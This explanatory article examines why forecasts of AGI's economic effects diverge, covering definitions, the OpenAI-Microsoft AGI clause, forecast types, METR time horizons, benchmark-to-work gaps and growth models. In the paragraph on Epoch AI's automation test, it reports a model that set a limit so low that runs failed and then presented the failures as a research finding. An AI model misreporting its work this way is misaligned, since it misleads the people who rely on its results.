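# Why the economic and social effects of artificial general intelligence are hard to predict

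## What AGI means and what is being forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Earlier AI programs each did one thing, such as playing chess or reading postcodes. A general system could move between law, programming and bookkeeping as a capable person can, and could learn an unfamiliar trade. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technology, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001.

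Economists, AI researchers and investors have made forecasts of AGI's effects that range between a productivity gain too small to notice and economic growth of 30% a year. The forecasts differ partly because people use "AGI" to mean different things.

### Definitions by ability

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition doesn't specify whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones, or whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages. A system that outperforms people at every desk job but cannot do physical work might meet the definition if "most" refers to wages in a rich country, but not if it refers to hours worked worldwide.

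In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. They called a system "Emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of them, and "Expert" at the 90th, with two more levels above that. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging. They deliberately left actual use out of the definition, so a system that can do the work counts as AGI even if law or custom prevents anyone from using it. One of their objections to OpenAI's definition was that it relies on economic value, which a system creates only when someone uses it.

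*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition so far. Its standard is the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which it divides into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score. The division is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. As the paper notes, the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would still be badly impaired.

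The definitions of AGI that can be checked most exactly come from researchers who promise the least about jobs and growth. Hendrycks and colleagues write that their score does not directly predict automation, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. In the closest successor to this score, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties. To assess economic effects, they look instead to trials of a system in the workflow where a firm would use it.

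Whether AGI already exists depends on the definition. Late in 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we built AGI" and that it had not changed the world much, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems of that year were not AGI under the well-educated-adult standard, because their abilities were too uneven to meet its requirement of parity across all the abilities. Forecast dates also depend on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, uses that 69-year gap to show how much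 forecasts depend on what is being forecast. It adds that people still disagree considerably when they share a definition and look at the same data.

Some critics think the vagueness serves a purpose. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that a promise about an undefined system in an undefined future is nearly impossible to check today, and so can hold investors' attention for years. This criticism applies well to loose talk of AGI but much less to the ten-part test, since anyone can run that test on a new model and publish the result.

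### Definitions by effect

Many forecasters instead use the term *transformative AI*, which they define by its effects, usually as AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. They can use this term without settling what intelligence is, and it describes the event that governments and investors care about. According to Reuters, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took a similar view in 2025 when he dismissed claims to have reached AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed world economic growth of 10% as the real test.

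Defining AGI by its economic effects causes problems when forecasting those effects. If one economist expects a future AI system to raise growth to 3% a year and another expects the same system to raise it to 15%, both must still agree that AI that meets Nadella's test will bring growth of 10%, because the test requires that growth. They will disagree instead about when such AI will arrive. The first will say "not for a very long time" and the second "soon", and a reader may mistake this for a disagreement about how fast the technology will improve. A definition by effect also gives no warning, since one can apply it only after the growth has happened.

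A similar problem arose in a commercial contract. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology that would lapse once OpenAI reached AGI. The 2019 contract, made public in the *Musk v. Altman* trial, used the charter's definition almost word for word, according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). A 2023 agreement included a financial criterion. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) quotes a report by The Information that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says this criterion supplemented the test of ability rather than replacing it.

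Because the contract defines AGI by profit, "AGI will make its developer rich" is true by definition. If OpenAI built a system that could do any desk job, but five rivals did the same within a month and price competition left little profit, the system would not count as AGI under the contract. Profit is also poor evidence that a system is general. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent.

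The parties have since dismantled the clause. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) then announced, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim, and Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which Reuters put at about 20% of revenue, would still stop once the panel confirmed AGI. A joint statement in February 2026 left the definition of AGI and the procedure for verifying it unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would run to 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone.

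### Six quantities that debate runs together

"How big will AGI be?" can mean what AGI can do, how widely people use it, how much it adds to output, how much its developer earns, how much power the developer gains, or what happens to everyone else. Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and the transformation of society. The last category is too coarse for economic questions, because a society can grow richer while the developer earns little or while most workers become worse off.

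Suppose a system can do everything an accountant does at a desk. Whether firms use it depends on its price and speed, who is liable for a wrong tax return, and whether regulators will accept returns signed by a machine. Even wide use might not raise output. If companies use the system to find tax loopholes and the tax office uses it to close them, the country does far more accounting but produces no more bread or housing.

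Even if output rises, the developer may gain little. If rivals have equally good systems, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running them, and the savings go to the clients who used to hire accountants. Profit also doesn't guarantee power, meaning the ability to get one's way against competitors and governments, since a government can tax a rich company, regulate it or break it up. A developer can also gain power without wide sales, if it keeps its best system for its own use or if an army comes to depend on its technology.

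A correct forecast of economic output would not be enough to predict how AGI affects workers, because their total pay also depends on the fraction of output they receive, which economists call the labour share. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60, a labour share of 60%. If AGI doubles output to 200 but the labour share falls to 20%, workers receive 40, a third less than before. If the labour share stays at 60%, they receive 120.

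A forecast also becomes less certain with each step in the chain. Someone who is 80% sure of each of five steps, given that the earlier ones happen, should be only 33% sure that all five will happen (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Many people who make confident statements about AGI have good evidence about the first quantity, what the systems can do, but are just as confident about the last.

### Output, productivity and compound growth

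Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. Economists correct it for inflation before they compare years. It can grow because more people work, because they have more machines and buildings to work with, or because the same people and machines produce more. The usual measure of that last source is *total factor productivity*, output per unit of labour and capital combined. In a country where 60% of income goes to workers and 40% to owners of capital, the standard calculation is:

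growth of output = growth of total factor productivity + 0.4 × growth of capital + 0.6 × growth of labour

If output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, then capital accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.6, and the remaining 1.2 points are productivity growth. Productivity growth is calculated as a remainder and not observed directly, so it includes any error in measuring the other terms. Separating it from growth in capital and labour matters for AI because a boom in building data centres can raise GDP without raising productivity. A hospital raises productivity if it treats more patients with the same staff and scanners.

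Small differences in growth rates become enormous with time, since each year's growth builds on the last.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 10 years (start = 1) | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 | 706 |

An economy growing at 2% a year doubles about twice in a lifetime. At 30% a year, it would double in under three years and be about 700 times larger within a generation. Because the effects would be so large, many economists find a 30% rate hard to believe, and those who take it seriously think it matters more than almost anything else.

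It also matters a great deal whether AI raises the *level* of output once or its *rate of growth* permanently. A technology that makes the whole economy 10% more productive over a decade adds just under one percentage point a year to growth, and then the extra growth stops. A permanent rise in growth from 2% to 3% a year looks about the same for those ten years, but after fifty years it leaves the economy 63% larger than it would have been. A forecast that AI will add a percentage point to growth is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster states how long the increase will last.

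### Point, interval and conditional forecasts

A *point forecast* is a single number, such as "growth of 2% in the 2030s". It is easy to quote but leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. For example, a forecaster might see a 90% chance of 2% growth and a 10% chance of 30% growth. The median, or middle, of that distribution is 2%. The average is 4.8%, a rate the forecaster doesn't expect in either scenario. Either number would be an honest summary, but a reader who saw only that number wouldn't learn about the 10% chance of 30% growth.

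An *interval forecast*, or credible interval, gives a range with a probability attached, such as an 80% chance that growth falls between 1% and 6%. A good forecaster's 80% intervals contain the true value about 80% of the time, but checking this requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting lacks such a record, and some economists doubt that anyone can put well-founded probabilities on these outcomes.

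A *conditional forecast* states what will happen if something else happens first. It can reveal disagreements that a single overall probability hides. Suppose one analyst gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of bringing explosive growth. Another gives it a 90% chance of arriving by then and an 11% chance of bringing explosive growth if it does. If both consider the chance of explosive growth without AGI negligible, each puts the overall chance of explosive growth at about 10%, even though they disagree about how likely AGI is and how likely it is to cause such growth. News of a breakthrough in AI would change the first analyst's overall forecast a lot and the second's hardly at all.

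A conditional forecast is useful only if people can observe whether its condition has been met, and if the condition does not contain the predicted result. Catastrophe bonds, whose buyers bear part of the cost of a disaster, show why the condition must be observable. According to Reuters, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what the bonds covered after a hurricane in 2008, and the market has since moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a named place. The forecast "If AGI arrives, growth will exceed 5%" lacks such a trigger. A better version would be "If by 2030 an AI system can complete nine in ten of the jobs on a named freelance website to the client's satisfaction, world growth over the next five years will average more than 5%." People could check whether that condition had been met, and it could be met without growth averaging more than 5%.

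## How uncertainty about AGI's abilities affects every later forecast

An economist who knew only that AGI had arrived would lack most of the information needed to forecast its effects. Two systems could match a well-educated adult on every mental test, yet one might take over most office work within a few years while the other stayed too expensive for all but a few laboratories. The economist would need to know which tasks the system can do, how often it fails, what it costs to run, and how many copies the available compute (the hardware that runs AI) can support. The forecast would also depend heavily on whether the system can do physical work and whether it can do AI research.

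### What the arrival of AGI leaves open

Two systems could get the same score on a test of skill but have different economic effects because one costs more to run. Suppose both match the skill and pace of a worker who earns $50 an hour, but one costs $100 an hour to run and the other costs $1. Replacing the worker with the $100 system would double what a firm pays for the work, so the firm would do it only where it could not find workers, for example to read scans at night for a remote hospital. With the $1 system, the firm would save $49 an hour. It would also use the system for work that nobody does today because it isn't worth $50 an hour, such as checking every old contract for mistakes.

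Some definitions of AGI include a cost limit, but a high one. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a survey from spring 2026, allows a system to cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. If a worker costs $50 an hour, the system could cost $250 an hour, so AGI could arrive under this definition while few firms had a reason to use it.

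Hourly prices also need correcting for speed and failure. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a guide from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. If the $100 system worked four times as fast as the worker, it would do an hour of the worker's work for $25 and undercut the worker after all. If it then failed at half its tasks, and the firm could spot the failures for free, the same amount of successful work would cost $50. Price already limits use. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks do not justify the price of Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's best models.

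The number of copies matters as much as the price of each. Suppose a company owns 100,000 AI chips. If each chip runs ten copies of a system, the company has a million copies. Working all 168 hours of the week, they replace about 4.2 million people on 40-hour weeks. If each copy instead needs ten chips, the same hardware replaces 42,000 people. The amount of hardware is easier to predict than the number of chips each copy will need. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the capacity of the largest data centres to grow 2.6-fold between 2024 and the end of 2030, far less than the hundredfold difference in chips per copy.

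Small differences in reliability grow large over a long job. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time, if its mistakes are independent and it doesn't catch them. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time. But real failures tend to cluster on certain tasks. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm can immediately automate the tasks the system always gets right if it can tell in advance which ones they are. Otherwise, it must check everything.

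A single score can hide how broad a system's abilities are. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable led in software engineering, 167 to 164. Most such tests do not measure physical skill at all. One of the main disputes among growth economists is how much the tasks that AI cannot do would hold back total output.

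An AI system that can do AI research could change all the other quantities, because it could help make its successors cheaper, broader and more reliable. Evaluators can already measure part of this ability. In a pilot trial for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the other group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. However, much research lacks a goal that can be measured with a clock, as this one could. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, another Anthropic model, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step up on checkable tasks. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

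### Why an average can describe no likely future

Some of these unknowns split the forecast into separate cases. For example, growth may follow very different paths depending on whether AI can automate AI research. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that AI adds 0.5 percentage points to yearly growth and a 20% chance that it adds 10. The average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.4 points, which, like the 4.8% in the earlier example of a point forecast, matches neither case. A government that planned its power stations and pensions around 2.4 points would be preparing for almost five times the extra growth that the likely case would bring, but only about a quarter of what the unlikely case would bring.

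Compounding makes the average more misleading still. Add each figure to ordinary growth of 2% a year and follow the economy for 25 years:

| Extra growth per year | Size after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points (80% chance) | 1.9 |
| 10 points (20% chance) | 17 |
| 2.4 points (the average rate) | 2.9 |

The average *size*, weighted by the same chances, is 4.9, well above the 2.9 that follows from the average rate. So the forecaster's 2.4 points is the wrong average for anyone who cares about how large the economy becomes.

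Combining the views of several people can produce the same problem. If four members of a panel expect 0.5 points and the fifth expects 10, their mean is again 2.4, which no member believes. Their median is 0.5, which doesn't reflect the fifth member's forecast at all.

### How forecasts of ability have fared

Forecasts of test scores are the best available record of how well people predict AI's abilities, because people can check them within a year or so. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and others, along with superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. In the survey of November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of tough programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon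 after the survey closed.

The miss was smaller than those percentages make it look. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that the leading models before it had solved three between them. But the institute had reported in a 2025 paper that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other tests.

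Scores can also jump too suddenly for forecasters to extrapolate from past trends. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment in it, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Because the setup alone changed the score by almost 30 points, even an exact forecast of the model's quality would not have been enough to predict its score.

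Forecasters have not always been too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked the predictions 421 people made around the start of 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of the year.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
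| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters' predictions were close on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. Their worst error was on revenue, where they predicted only about half the actual figure, even though they were enthusiasts and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

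Epoch AI also found that respondents who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the year's results about as accurately as those who expected them later. People can agree on next year's test scores but disagree about what those scores mean, so a good record of forecasting them does little to show whose view of the 2040s is right.

### Time horizons

Most tests have a maximum score, so they can't measure further progress once every model reaches it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposes a measure without a fixed maximum. The researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then run an AI model on the same tasks. They fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each length of task. The model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the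 time on tasks that take people two hours, however long the model itself takes.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows about tenfold a year, so 27 hours would become about 2,700 hours in two years, well over a working year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives a slower doubling time of about 196 days over the whole record since 2019. At that rate, 27 hours would become about 350 hours in two years.

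Even experts on this measure have underestimated how fast it would grow. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be above 15 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The expert panel made a similar error in the spring. Its median expert expected the horizon for 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a model measured before the survey closed had already reached 3.1. The panel's median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, yet if the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 3.1 to eight hours in about five months.

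The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis of METR's earlier tasks, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the recent pace, a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress, so it matters more to a firm that wants to use today's model than to someone forecasting the 2030s.

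However, the same proportional increase in task length may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks which take people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Progress from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, on which every degree represents the same amount of extra heat. A straight line on a chart of time horizons is therefore not enough by itself to show that ability, let alone economic value, is growing at a steady rate.

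### From test scores to paid work

Test designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark, and companies train models on such tasks for the same reason, but much paid work can't be marked this way. METR's November update included a few tasks that call for judgment, one of which required models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that METR still rated the best attempt "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

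Tests also leave out context. An accountant, for example, knows which client always sends receipts late and what the tax inspector objected to last year. METR writes its tasks so that an outsider can start on them at once, and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knew the project might need far less time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do an experienced employee's day of work.

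An AI system's economic value also depends on the cost of its errors. Suppose a system does a $50 task for $1 and gets it wrong 5% of the time, while a worker gets it wrong 1% of the time. If a mistake costs $20 to fix, the average total cost is $2 for the system and $50.20 for the worker. If a mistake costs $5,000, as a wrong tax return might, the system costs $251 and the worker $100. A reviewer who caught every mistake for $15 would bring the system's cost down to about $16, plus occasional repairs. The system's value would then depend mainly on how cheaply people can check its work.

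*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results as it would an employee's work. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A manager given work like this must find the flaw before the rest is useful.

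This suggests that economic effects could come in jumps. A model that goes from meeting 30% of a task's requirements to meeting 65% may save a firm little, while the last few percentage points let the firm hand the task over to it. Hong and colleagues had to drop a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models and found that none met the standard for an employee.

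*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives the largest estimate of the gap, using data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to convert scores on Epoch's index into time horizons, and some of the tasks that staff gave the models may have been impossible. Even if the true ratio were a tenth as large, a forecast that treated a benchmark horizon as a measure of usable labour would be badly wrong.

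Hard tests of professional work lead to a similar conclusion. Kan and colleagues collected 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on the adapted version of ARC-AGI-3, came first with 19.3%. Part of the shortfall came from safety filters that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, so a model's abilities also differ from what its developer lets customers use.

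### When experts expect AGI

The expert panel's survey of spring 2026 asked about a demanding version of AGI, a system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts gave a 25% chance that the date would be 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance that it would be after 2065.

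Headlines usually omit the assumption. Someone who held both of the median expert's views would put the chance of such a system at only 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 20% by 2039.

People who run AI companies expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. Sarma and colleagues noted in early 2026 that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top laboratories, expected it within one to four years. Part of the gap comes from the panel's stricter definition. Company leaders are worth listening to because they see unreleased models that the panel cannot, but they also raise money on the promise of AGI, which is a reason to doubt their forecasts.

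Surveys of AI researchers don't give a firm date for AGI. In the surveys that Sarma and colleagues review, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. Rewording the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. An economist who needs a date for a growth model would do better to run the model with several dates.

### Whether the uncertainty ends once the systems exist

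If AGI is built, measuring it would remove some of this uncertainty. Buyers can look up the price of an existing model, and researchers can run trials like METR's on it. Neither is possible for a system that hasn't been built yet.

But people who use today's systems still disagree about what those systems can do. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave Fable 5.2 a series of hard assignments before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called it "almost" AGI by a definition limited to intellectual tasks at a computer. Its business plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of MBA students had written it, but Mollick stopped the experiment before learning whether the model could run a business. It also built a literature course that was accurate but dull, and Mollick couldn't always tell whether the model lacked taste or the instructions had been too vague.

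Access to a company's internal evidence does not remove this uncertainty. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders know even less, because Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

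Measurement also gets harder as systems improve. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR has since added longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of the human times for them are estimates. Timing people properly on a month-long task requires paying several experts for a month each.

New models also replace old ones before researchers can finish studying their effects. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The best score on the test by Kan and colleagues rose from 12% to 19.3% in the month after its launch. A careful study of how a model changes a firm's output can take a year or more, and by then the firm is probably using a different model.

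## Why growth models disagree so widely

Economists forecast AI's effect on output with growth models, sets of equations that describe how an economy turns workers, machines and ideas into goods and services. Published results range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to incomes that become infinite before 2060. Modelers mostly agree on the mathematics but make different assumptions. Starting with the simplest model and adding to it shows which assumption leads to which result.

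### A small saving on a few tasks

The best-known low estimate comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that when one part of an economy becomes slightly more productive, the whole economy gains by the size of the improvement times that part's share of output. If electricity makes up 2% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper to generate, total productivity rises by about 0.2%. Acemoglu estimated that over ten years AI would affect tasks worth about 4.6% of output and cut their costs by 14.4% on average:

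0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Total factor productivity would be 0.66% higher after ten years, which adds less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth.

People who accept the formula can still disagree about its inputs. Jones and Tonetti report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that Aghion and Bunel (2024) questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, about ten times his estimate. There is also reason to go lower, because the evidence on cost savings comes mostly from tasks that are fairly easy for AI, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) points out.

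Acemoglu's figure is a reasonable estimate for a modest technology, but AGI would break several of its premises. AGI could do most intellectual work, so it would affect far more than 4.6% of output. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose, for one of their calculations, that half of this pays for cognitive work. If AGI cut the cost of that third of the economy by 80%, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of 27%, which is 40 times the original estimate and amounts to about 2.4% a year for ten years. Even this result would be unreliable, because the theorem behind the formula is exact only for small changes. The formula also doesn't allow for an economy that reorganises itself once a third of its work costs almost nothing, or for AI that invents things.

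### When most tasks cost nothing

To handle large changes, economists use a task model, in which total output depends on the amount of every task that people or machines perform:

output = (average over all tasks of x^((s−1)/s))^(s/(s−1))

Here x is the amount of a given task and s is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If the price of one task falls by 10% relative to the others, firms increase their relative use of it by roughly 10% × s. At s = 0, firms use tasks in fixed proportions, just as a carmaker needs four wheels for each car however cheap wheels become.

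At s = 0.5, output equals one divided by the average of 1/x. With 100 workers and 100 tasks, one worker on each, x is 1 everywhere and output is 1. If AI then does 50 of the tasks at no cost and in unlimited amounts, 1/x falls to zero for those tasks. The 50 freed workers join the other 50, so each remaining task has two workers and its 1/x is one half. The average of 1/x over all 100 tasks is now one quarter, so output is 4.

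If AI does a share *a* of the tasks, the same steps give an output of 1/(1 − a)². That is 100 when AI does 90% of tasks and 10,000 when it does 99%. For other values of s below 1, the exponent 2 becomes 1/(1 − s):

| Elasticity s | 50% of tasks automated | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 370 | 130,000 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 10,000 | 100 million |

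As s approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit. When s is 1 or above, a free and unlimited supply of a single task is enough to make output infinite. No task is essential in that case, because the economy can always use more of the free one instead. Most economists think this is absurd and set s below 1.

The remaining tasks are then bottlenecks. The growth economist Charles Jones calls them "weak links" and illustrates them with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 because of a failed seal. In the worked example, automating the first 1% of tasks raises output by 2%, while going from 98% to 99% quadruples it. Jones (2026) therefore argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only after AI has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

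The calculation also assumes that workers freed by AI are just as productive in other jobs, such as an accountant who moves to a hospital ward. If they stayed idle instead, output at s = 0.5 would only double when AI did half the tasks, and would rise tenfold rather than a hundredfold at 90%. Jones and Tonetti make this more cautious assumption and find that, with s at 0.3, infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work would raise GDP by a little under a fifth. If the freed workers were fully productive elsewhere, GDP would rise by nearly 80% with the same inputs. Software is about 2% of GDP, and making it infinitely productive would add about 2% even at s = 0.5 if the freed workers stayed idle.

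### Baumol effects and the value of s

With s below 1, a task that becomes very cheap also becomes a small part of the economy. Spending moves to whatever is still slow and costly, such as nursing or house repairs, and economic growth comes to depend on how quickly those services improve. Economists call this a *Baumol effect*, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why live music and schooling keep getting more expensive.

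Computers are the standard example. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US growth has stayed near 2% a year. Jones and Tonetti add that computers' share of income in US business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. A model with s below 1 predicts this. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, its share of income should have grown as its price collapsed.

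In Aghion, Jones and Jones's (2019) model of AI, machines can take over more and more tasks for a long time without speeding up growth, because the automated tasks shrink as a share of the economy and the remaining tasks limit growth. This fits a century in which automation spread and growth stayed steady. But growth can explode in the same model if AI takes over every task in both production and research.

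Economists who agree that s is below 1 still choose quite different values. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms swap machines for workers. Those studies mostly give estimates between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the value for swapping one task for another must be lower. Epoch AI's GATE, a model that simulates the effects of AI automation on the whole economy, uses 0.61, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Both values are within the range of published estimates, but with 90% of tasks automated and workers free to move, output rises 27-fold if s is 0.3 and 370-fold if it is 0.61, a difference of almost fourteen times.

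### From a larger economy to faster growth

A hundredfold rise in output is explosive growth only if it happens quickly, and it might take centuries. At 30% growth a year, it would take less than 18 years. Spread over 50 years, it would mean growth of just under 10% a year, and over a century, less than 5%. To predict growth rates, the task model therefore needs a theory of how fast automation spreads.

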